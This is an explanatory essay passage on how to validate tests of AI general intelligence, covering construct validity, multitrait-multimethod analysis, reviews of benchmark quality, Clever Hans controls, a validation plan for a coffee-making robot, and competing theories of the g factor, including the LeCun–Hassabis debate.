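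Freiesleben is right that researchers must make predictions before anyone can check them, but his starting point is more doubtful. He suggests the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used, so that words such as "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning. If a model scores very well on reasoning but poorly on working memory, which the theory doesn't lead anyone to expect, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still learning how to design them. But a researcher who always blamed the benchmarks would never find out if machines' abilities are related to one another differently from ours.

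Correlations between language models' scores can also come from shared training data or from size. Borsboom's condition suggests checking this by changing the trait and seeing whether the score changes too. Cronbach and Meehl had recommended a similar check for coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test is responding to a real improvement, but if only the scores rise, the test is a poor measure of ability. Spiesberger and colleagues in effect applied this rule when they retrained Olmo 3 on reworked puzzles and checked whether the gain carried over to a different set.

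### Trait or format?

Any test score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) showed how to separate the two. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with those from tests that measure the same trait by other methods. It has *discriminant validity* if its scores don't correlate too highly with those from tests of different traits, even when the tests use the same method. Checking for both requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

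Here are some invented correlations for a group of AI systems.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Memory, multiple choice | Reasoning, practical task | Memory, practical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Memory, multiple choice | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning, practical task | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Memory, practical task | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

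These scores mostly reflect the format of the test, because scores on the two reasoning tests, which use different formats, correlate at only 0.3, while reasoning and memory scores correlate at 0.8 when the format is the same.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose each score is the sum of four unrelated parts: something common to all the tests, the trait, the format and random error. If the parts have the same shares in every test, the correlation between two tests is the total share of the parts they have in common:

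common = 0.2

common + trait = 0.3

common + format = 0.8

The trait therefore accounts for 10% of the variation, the format for 60%, and error for 10%. The remaining 20% is common to all the tests. Someone who had run only the multiple-choice tests might have attributed the 0.8 correlation between them to general intelligence.

Real results can look just as bad. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Classmates' ratings of one another on different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of a trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The classmates had apparently rated how much they liked someone, or something equally broad, rather than four separate traits.

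A test of general intelligence needs a slightly different version of this check. The trait should show up in every mental task, so a high correlation between reasoning and memory doesn't count against the test. But the test must measure something distinct from skill at multiple choice, familiarity with one benchmark, or following formatting instructions. Testers can only establish this by using formats that have very little in common.

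### How benchmark designers have done

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often designers of language-model benchmarks attempt checks of this kind. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language research. They filtered these by keyword, then with a language model, and finally by hand, which left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

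About 22% of the papers never defined what they were measuring. Of those that did, 48% used a contested definition, so only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Sampling was often weak. In 12% of the papers, the designers took questions only from convenient datasets, and in another 27% they did so in part. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

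Convenient test questions can hide a model's weaknesses. Competition problems written for students without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that solves them may still make mistakes with larger numbers, which language models have had difficulty with, and testing it on more problems of the same kind would not reveal this.

Most papers in the review had one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general picture, but the shares are so far from good practice that moderate errors wouldn't change that picture.

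Bean and colleagues also assess GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems that its designers recommended for probing reasoning. Solving the problems takes reading, reasoning and calculation, and a low score could come from a weakness in any of the three. The review therefore recommends letting models answer with an expression such as 3 × 14 + 6, which the scoring software then calculates. Models also did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, probably because they had seen the originals in training. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that its designers should have explained how such problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly.

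### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's idea on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and dropped eight that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed.

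If the labels were informative, two reasoning benchmarks should produce more similar rankings than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Often they didn't. Except for summarisation, rankings for different capabilities were about as similar as rankings for the same capability.

Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model gave each AI system a single ability, and the other gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then checked which model better predicted the hidden answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, allowing separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, which was less than the 0.016 improvement for two reasoning benchmarks.

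Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Rankings on benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all.

For three of the concepts, the benchmarks came in several formats, so Desai and colleagues could compare the influence of format and concept. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks that use a language model to mark free-form answers formed their own cluster. When the analysis distinguished only these from all the others, a shared concept no longer predicted any extra agreement. However, the benchmarks were not designed to cover every concept in every format, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

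The method can also reveal when a single test is mislabelled. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. For example, one question says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias for a new model.

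Desai and colleagues caution that two bias benchmarks may disagree because each measures a different, legitimate kind of bias. And if one general ability drives most scores, as the factor studies suggest, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will agree even if both are well made. They recommend subtracting that general component in future work. For now, their result means that a model's rank in "reasoning" adds little information to its rank in "knowledge", though the questions may still require reasoning.

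### From tested cases to new ones

Even a test that measures the right trait covers a limited number of cases. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, July 2026) analyses when we may *project* a result, which means extending it to untested cases.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this difficulty with a puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue if nobody does. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so the observations alone can't settle what colour the next one will be. Benchmarks raise the same problem. A model that answers a thousand legal questions correctly may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering legal questions when given the relevant texts. Both descriptions fit all thousand results, and would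 fit another thousand correct answers to questions of the same kind. A single request that requires the model to find the law could distinguish between them.

Reynolds proposes listing the system, the population of tasks, the conditions, the outcome and the period for both the tested cases and the new ones. Wherever the two lists differ, the claim needs further evidence. For example, a test of a bare model on supplied texts differs in nearly every respect from a law firm's use of a product that searches a database and produces drafts for a lawyer to check.

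His main point is that a conclusion drawn by combining two well-supported findings may be wrong. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fake citations in an application's drafts. These findings don't show that the final memos are safe. If the application overlooks a decisive case one time in five and nobody checks for missing cases, a fifth of the memos will be seriously wrong even though both findings are true. In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucinations", meaning false or unsupported statements, because the tools drew on reliable databases. Researchers later found hallucinations in answers to more than 17% of queries put to two of the leading products.

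A test has to match the claim it is meant to support. To show that a system can handle new types of puzzle, testers have to hold back whole types, not just some puzzles of each type. Repeating a trial on one system gives a better estimate of that system's performance but doesn't show how the next version will perform.

Reynolds applies this reasoning to general intelligence too. Success in law, mathematics and programming fits the hypothesis that a system is general, but it also fits narrower ones, such as that the system does well on short tasks in familiar formats. Testing a fourth subject in the same format doesn't distinguish between these hypotheses, but testers can still accumulate evidence if they keep looking for cases where the hypotheses predict different results.

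### Clever Hans and altered questions

The best-known false pass exposed by experiment was that of Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. Von Osten was not a fraud, and Hans could answer other people when von Osten was absent. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by changing one condition at a time. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner. People tensed slightly as Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and he had learned to stop at that moment.

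Giving Hans more sums would not have revealed this, because he would have got them right. Pfungst had to guess what Hans might be using instead of arithmetic, then test him without it.

Testers can give a machine the answer options without the question. If it still beats guessing, the options contain clues. They can also give the test to a system that plainly lacks the ability being tested. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A real agent that scored 50% on those tasks would be only 12 percentage points better than one that did nothing.

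Altering the questions is the most flexible check. Testers need some changes that should leave the answer the same, such as new names, a new layout or an irrelevant sentence, and some that should change it, such as replacing "large" with "small" in a question about a trophy and a suitcase. A system that ignored everything except a few keywords could handle the first kind perfectly but would fail on the second.

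People should take both versions for comparison. If a machine falls from 90% to 60% and people fall from 92% to 88%, 26 points of the machine's 30-point drop need a special explanation. Detecting a small drop takes many questions. With 100 separate questions in each version and scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions in each version, the standard error is below 2 points. Altering the same questions, instead of using separate ones, usually reduces it further.

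Averages can hide the effect of altering questions. Reynolds describes a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the typical comparison, a model's overall score moved by less than one percentage point, but its scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven on average, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Testers should repeat the unaltered questions to find out how much.

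### Competence and performance

These controls guard against false passes. To guard against false failures, testers need to distinguish *competence*, what a system can do, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. For example, people who lose track of a long sentence because they are tired still know the grammar of their language. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous in the 1960s.

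Examining test-takers' mistakes is a good way to tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or some other obstacle. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a mathematics test on which many students misread the questions, which makes a low score weak evidence of poor mathematics. With a machine, testers can remove the suspected obstacle and run the test again. If a model has to answer in a strict computer format, they can test its command of that format separately. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves, its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled, which shows that much of its earlier failure came from the test conditions rather than a lack of ability.

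Anyone can excuse any failure this way, however, so defenders should follow the same rule as critics and name the obstacle before the retest. The help must also not do the work. Suppose a model gets ten attempts at a question with four options and passes if any attempt is right. Pure guessing would succeed with probability

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%

A fairer rule would allow another attempt only when the software can't read the answer, without revealing whether the answer was right. Testers can also give the same accommodation to a system known to lack the ability. If its score rises as much as that of the system being tested, the accommodation has made the test easier to pass without the ability.

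### A validation plan for the coffee test

A robot that makes coffee in unfamiliar kitchens might be generally intelligent, good at household chores, or good only at making coffee. A validation plan has to start with a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. For example, the claim could be that robots that do well on the coffee test can also learn other household chores they have never practised. Researchers can then check the claim using Kane's four steps.

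| Step | What has to be true | How to check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A pass means that the robot made the coffee | Judges watch recordings and note any help from the occupant | A robot that only asks questions sometimes passes, because kind occupants do the rest |
| Generalisation | The result holds for other homes of the same kind | Draw homes at random from a list and count only the first visit to each | Success depends heavily on a few familiar appliances |
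| Extrapolation | Good coffee-makers also learn other chores | Set unannounced chores, such as repotting a plant or sorting rubbish by local rules | Coffee scores don't predict scores on these chores |
| Implications | The result justifies calling the robot generally intelligent | Add tasks outside the home and away from physical work | The robot learns chores but nothing else |

The number of homes limits how precise the result can be, and ten cups in one kitchen count as only one home. A robot that succeeds in 45 of 50 homes has a success rate between about 79% and 96%.

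The kitchen test also needs a Clever Hans control. Occupants know where they keep the coffee and may glance at the right cupboard when the robot gets close. On half of the visits, a stranger who has never been in the house could replace the occupant, who would answer the robot's questions by telephone. If the robot does much worse with the stranger, it has been relying on people's cues more than on its ability to find things in a kitchen.

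Testers can move the mugs or cover the machine's logo, which should make little difference to what the robot does. They can also fill the coffee tin with rice, which should make a large difference, because a robot that understands the task will stop and ask, while one that has learned a sequence of movements may brew the rice.

To separate intelligence from control of a body, each robot's software could also take the coffee test without the robot, by directing a person over a video call. If the robots' coffee scores correlated strongly with their scores for stacking boxes, but hardly at all with how well the same software directed a person, the test would mostly measure control of a body. A person could also steer any robot that failed, to check that a limit of its body wasn't being mistaken for a lack of intelligence.

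Two experiments would test what causes a high score. In one, engineers give a robot many more hours of practice at making coffee, then test it on coffee and on the unannounced chores. If only the coffee improves, high scores can come from practice at the tested task alone. In the other, they stop the robot from using anything it learns during the visit, without affecting its movements. If it does just as well, it wasn't learning about the kitchen.

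The plan should have several teams try to build narrow robots that pass the test by rehearsal and can do nothing else. If they built twenty and none passed, the false-pass rate for such robots would probably be below 14%. If general systems pass 90% of the time, a pass would then be at least 0.9 / 0.14 ≈ 6.4 times as likely from a general system as from a narrow robot, enough to raise a 10% chance of generality to about 42%. A better team might still build a narrow robot that passes, so the estimate would need updating as engineering improved.

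Correlations require a fair number of different robots, and there may be too few now. With only one robot, testers could still run the controls and the experiments. They could also skip the coffee task and give the robot unannounced chores, since they wanted the coffee task to show whether it could learn such chores.

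## Is there one underlying capacity to measure?

Critics who say that a robot can make coffee and still lack general intelligence assume that general intelligence is something a robot could have or lack. Psychologists have never agreed that even people have it. They accept that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but disagree about why.

### A single cause

Realists hold that general intelligence is a real property that causes people who have more of it to do better at many tasks. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls this the most common interpretation of the general factor, g. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this view with several cheap thermometers in different places, whose readings rise and fall together because temperature causes all of them. The alternative is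 that g is more like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause any of them to succeed.

The realists' best argument is what Spearman called the "indifference of the indicator", meaning that it hardly matters what the questions are about. Matrix puzzles and vocabulary questions look nothing alike, yet both load highly on g. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, adds that people can do algebraic topology, although that capacity certainly didn't evolve for the purpose. This would be surprising if the mind were only a collection of special-purpose skills.

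The main weakness of realism about g is that after more than a century, nobody has established what g is. Researchers have proposed brain size, working memory and mental processing speed, among other things, but none is generally accepted. This doesn't refute realism, since people measured temperature long before anyone could explain it, but other explanations remain possible.

Even if g causes differences between people, it might not be a cause within any one person. Borsboom and two colleagues drew this distinction in 2003, and Borsboom returned to it in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), a reply to Weinberger, who thinks a real cause must operate within individuals. The distinction matters for machines because the tester usually wants to know about a particular model, and a factor that explains why some language models score higher than others need not correspond to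 anything inside that model.

### Many small abilities

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed, at first by rolling dice, that test scores can correlate even if no single cause underlies them all. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds. A bond might be an inherited trait, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought. Each test draws on some of these bonds, and any two tests have some in common, so their scores correlate.

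Suppose there are 100 bonds, whose strengths vary from person to person independently of one another. A matrix test draws on a random 64 of them and a vocabulary test on a random 49. On average, 64% of the 49 bonds, or about 31, will affect both scores. The correlation is

shared bonds / √(bonds in test 1 × bonds in test 2) = 31.4 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56

The one-factor model gave the same correlation for tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, which are the square roots of 0.64 and 0.49. Test scores alone therefore can't show which model is right. *Measuring mental capacity*, which fits a modern version of Thomson's model, calls the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

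Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who defended g, looked for other kinds of evidence against Thomson's account. On that account, a test with a high loading on g should draw on many bonds, but some very narrow tests have high loadings. Repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards should use mostly the same bonds, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Brain damage should weaken many abilities at once, but it sometimes removes one and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are robust.

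Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed what he meant to explain. If any bond can help with any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs". This is a fair criticism of the claim that chance alone produces the correlations. But two people with the same total could be strong in quite different bonds, so Thomson's model doesn't require a single property that both have to the same degree. *Life Beyond "General Intelligence"* sets out a similar, recent theory in which tests overlap in the mental processes they use and IQ is an index of specific abilities.

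### Abilities that help one another grow

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. For example, a better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. They compared the mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also had more kinds of plants and fish, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists could explain the pattern by how the parts of a lake affect one another, without looking for a substance that good lakes contain.

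Their model, called *mutualism*, borrows an equation from population biology:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is the level of ability i, and a_i is how fast it grows. K_i is the level it would reach without help, which depends on such things as the brain systems behind it. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

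x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from each of the others.

Suppose vocabulary and reasoning each contribute a quarter of their level to the other. Ben has a limit of 15 for both abilities. Ana has the same limit for reasoning but 30 for vocabulary.

| | Limit for vocabulary | Limit for reasoning | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
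| Ben | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Ana | 30 | 15 | 36 | 24 |

Ana ends up better at reasoning too, although her only initial advantage was in vocabulary. If the two limits were uncorrelated and equally spread across a population, the final abilities would still correlate at about 0.47.

With more abilities, much weaker help between them is enough to make them correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities and uncorrelated limits, and set every influence of one ability on another (M_ij) to 0.05. The final abilities correlated at close to 0.5, about the same as real test scores, and a model with one general factor fitted them well. When they set these influences to zero, the correlations disappeared. They got similar results when about 5% of the influences were negative, so that a few abilities held others back.

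The simulation proves that a general factor can appear without a single cause, but not that this happens in people. The best evidence that it does comes from studies that follow people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 24 on vocabulary and matrix puzzles, and retested 566 of them about 18 months later. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at the puzzles, and those who started out better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these results far better than a model in which g drove both. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

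Both studies only observed people, so another influence, such as a good school, could have produced some of the pattern. The psychologist Gilles Gignac also objects that g is stable from about the age of three, whereas mutualism seems to predict that correlations strengthen through childhood. Van der Maas and a colleague have disputed his reasoning. In the 2017 review, van der Maas and his co-authors accept that a common cause, overlapping bonds and mutual help may all play a part.

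An experiment that improved only someone's vocabulary could separate these explanations better than more correlations could. If g is the only link between vocabulary and reasoning, the person's reasoning should stay the same. If the two abilities share bonds, reasoning should improve as far as the practice strengthened the shared ones. If they help each other grow, reasoning should develop faster from then on. Researchers can hardly run this experiment cleanly on children, but they could train copies of one language model differently and compare them. The answer might differ between language models and people, and Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which developers improve separate skills in parallel, is another possibility with no close human equivalent.

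### Nothing beyond the measurement

Operationalists define general intelligence as performance on a stated test under stated conditions, without looking for an underlying cause. The American physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" for measuring it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the test measures real intelligence.

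Bridgman had good reason to be strict. Physicists had long talked about distant events happening at the same time without specifying how anyone would check. Einstein then showed that whether two such events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman wanted to prevent more mistakes of this kind. According to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, psychologists took up his idea far more eagerly than physicists did. One of them, Edwin Boring, had already defined intelligence in 1923 as what intelligence tests measure.

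The advice to state the conditions is still useful. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness than with the other. An operationalist would report both scores and refuse to say which was its true ability.

Taken strictly, though, the doctrine implies that any change to a test's procedure changes what the test measures. A coffee test in which the occupant answers questions by telephone would define a different trait from one in which the occupant stands in the kitchen, so nobody could call either version the better test. Agreement between tests would also mean nothing, because two readings can confirm each other only if they are of the same thing. *Operationism again* compares such agreement to a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their belly both reading 37.

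*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) defends Boring's definition for a different reason. If mutualism is correct, g is an index that causes nothing, so it is useless to look for it in the genes or the brain. A total score is then only a sum of points, and choosing between two ways of adding them up is a practical matter that depends mainly on which predicts better. One can still criticise a test on this view, but only for predicting badly.

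### What a system would do

A wine glass is fragile even if it spends its whole life in a cupboard, because it would break if someone dropped it. Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition. On a dispositional view, general intelligence is what a system would do across a very wide range of cases, most of which nobody will ever test. Every test is then a sample. One way to write this is

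capacity = Σ w_c × P(success in case c)

where w_c is the weight of each case and the weights add up to 1. Shieber's defence of the Turing test has this form, since he asks what share of all possible conversations a machine could handle.

This view explains misleading test results without supposing any hidden cause. A rehearsed robot passes because it succeeds in the sampled cases, but it would fail in most others. However, someone has to choose the cases and their weights. Suppose a robot makes coffee on 90% of its visits to ordinary homes and 20% of its visits to houseboats and campsites. If ordinary homes have 95% of the weight, its capacity is 86.5%. If the two groups count equally, the same robot's capacity is 55%.

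A disposition also doesn't explain much. Saying that a robot made the coffee because it was disposed to make coffee only repeats the observation. Freiesleben considers a similar fallback position for people who want capabilities to be real causes. They could identify a language model's capabilities with its behaviour, but its behaviour on reasoning tasks doesn't cause its behaviour on tasks about other people's beliefs. The two may only be correlated. Block would add that his machine with the enormous table has every disposition a tester could test for and still doesn't think.

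### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He objected to using the term for human-level intelligence because, he said, human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said people "suck" at because they can't remember and search enough positions.

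Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He called brains "extremely general". He conceded that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he said that in theory a general system's architecture "is capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory". He thought that human brains and AI foundation models come close to this. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

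LeCun then explained that he mainly objected to using the word "general" for "human level", because people are extremely specialised (*Can AI Ever Match Humans?*, The Hans India). He and three colleagues developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They write that people, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

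Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. LeCun is right that nobody is general if the word means able to do everything, but people qualify if it means able to handle or learn a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Carlsen's losses to computers are irrelevant under the second definition. Hassabis's argument from unlimited time and memory is weaker than his argument from the invention of chess. With unlimited time and memory, a simple program that tries every possible solution in turn could also solve a great many problems, and nobody would call it intelligent. People have learned, within a lifetime, to do things very unlike anything their ancestors did, which is much better evidence of generality.

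### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise them as showing that no single learning or search method works best on every problem. The theorems are about performance averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally.

A player opens three of four boxes, each containing a red or a blue ball, and guesses the colour in the fourth. There are 16 ways to fill the boxes. Each sequence of three colours the player might see fits two of them, one with red in the last box and one with blue, so any rule for guessing is right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases. Guessing the more common colour among the first three does no better than guessing the less common one.

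The first three boxes were no guide to the fourth because all arrangements were counted equally. The result changes if some arrangements are more likely than others. Suppose all four balls are red 40% of the time and all blue 40% of the time, and the other 14 arrangements share the remaining 20% equally. Guessing that the fourth ball is the more common colour in the first three boxes is now right about 89% of the time, and guessing the other colour is right about 11% of the time.

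The theorems therefore show that no learner can do well without assumptions about what the world is like. They rule out a method that beats every other on all problems, which is a good reason not to define general intelligence that way. They still allow a method that learns well across the enormous variety of problems with some regularity to discover. Most of the problems they average over have no pattern, like boxes filled by coin tosses, and failing at those doesn't show that a learner is narrow.

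The theorems also don't refute Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because it gives simple environments more weight and so doesn't count all problems equally. Goldfeder and colleagues call that measure unrealistic for a separate reason. They argue that a machine with finite resources can't be strong in every environment, because if it spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero.

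That argument treats tasks as if each needed its own share of effort, but learning one task can also help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this for tasks with a common structure, but reply that tasks can also interfere with one another during training. They add that AlphaFold, a system built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress by concentrating on one problem, and conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be left to different AI systems. But recent work in robotics favours more general systems. Figure's robot did far better at household chores after broad training on human movement, and general-purpose language models now outrank purpose-built robot controllers on Playground's list. A theorem about all possible problems can't settle whether a specialist beats a generalist at a real task, which has to be tested by experiment.

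### What remains of the criticism

Suppose again that a robot makes good coffee in fifty unfamiliar houses but can't learn to lay a table. A realist about general intelligence can say that the test failed to measure it, because something else caused the robot's success. Someone who accepts Thomson's bonds or mutualism can say that there was no single capacity for the test to measure. On this view, the robot has some of the abilities that usually go together in people and lacks others, and the mistake was to expect it to have them all.

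On the dispositional view, making coffee in the fifty houses was a poor sample of the tasks that count. A strict operationalist has to say that the test did measure coffee-making under those conditions and that laying a table is a different test, but can still report that scores on one don't predict scores on the other. That is most of what the critic wanted to establish. People who hold any of these views can therefore agree that the robot's success at making coffee was a poor guide to what else it could learn.

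The criticism still applies if LeCun is right. He and three colleagues propose to measure how quickly a system learns new and useful tasks, because testing skills one at a time would never end. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence without the word "general". In 2026 LeCun also suggested that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. By that standard, a test of practised skills can miss what matters even if general intelligence doesn't exist. But LeCun and his colleagues don't specify which tasks are useful, and a system that learned new languages quickly and new physical skills slowly would have no single speed of learning.

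For many purposes, it is enough to ask which abilities matter. A hospital choosing a robot to deliver medicines at night needs to know whether it can find its way around crowded corridors, notice a spill and call a nurse when something looks wrong. The hospital doesn't need a theory of g or evidence about unrelated abilities. This works less well for someone who wants a machine to help with whatever comes up, because they can't list the tasks in advance. They need to know how well it handles tasks that nobody prepared it for, regardless of whether that depends on one capacity or many.
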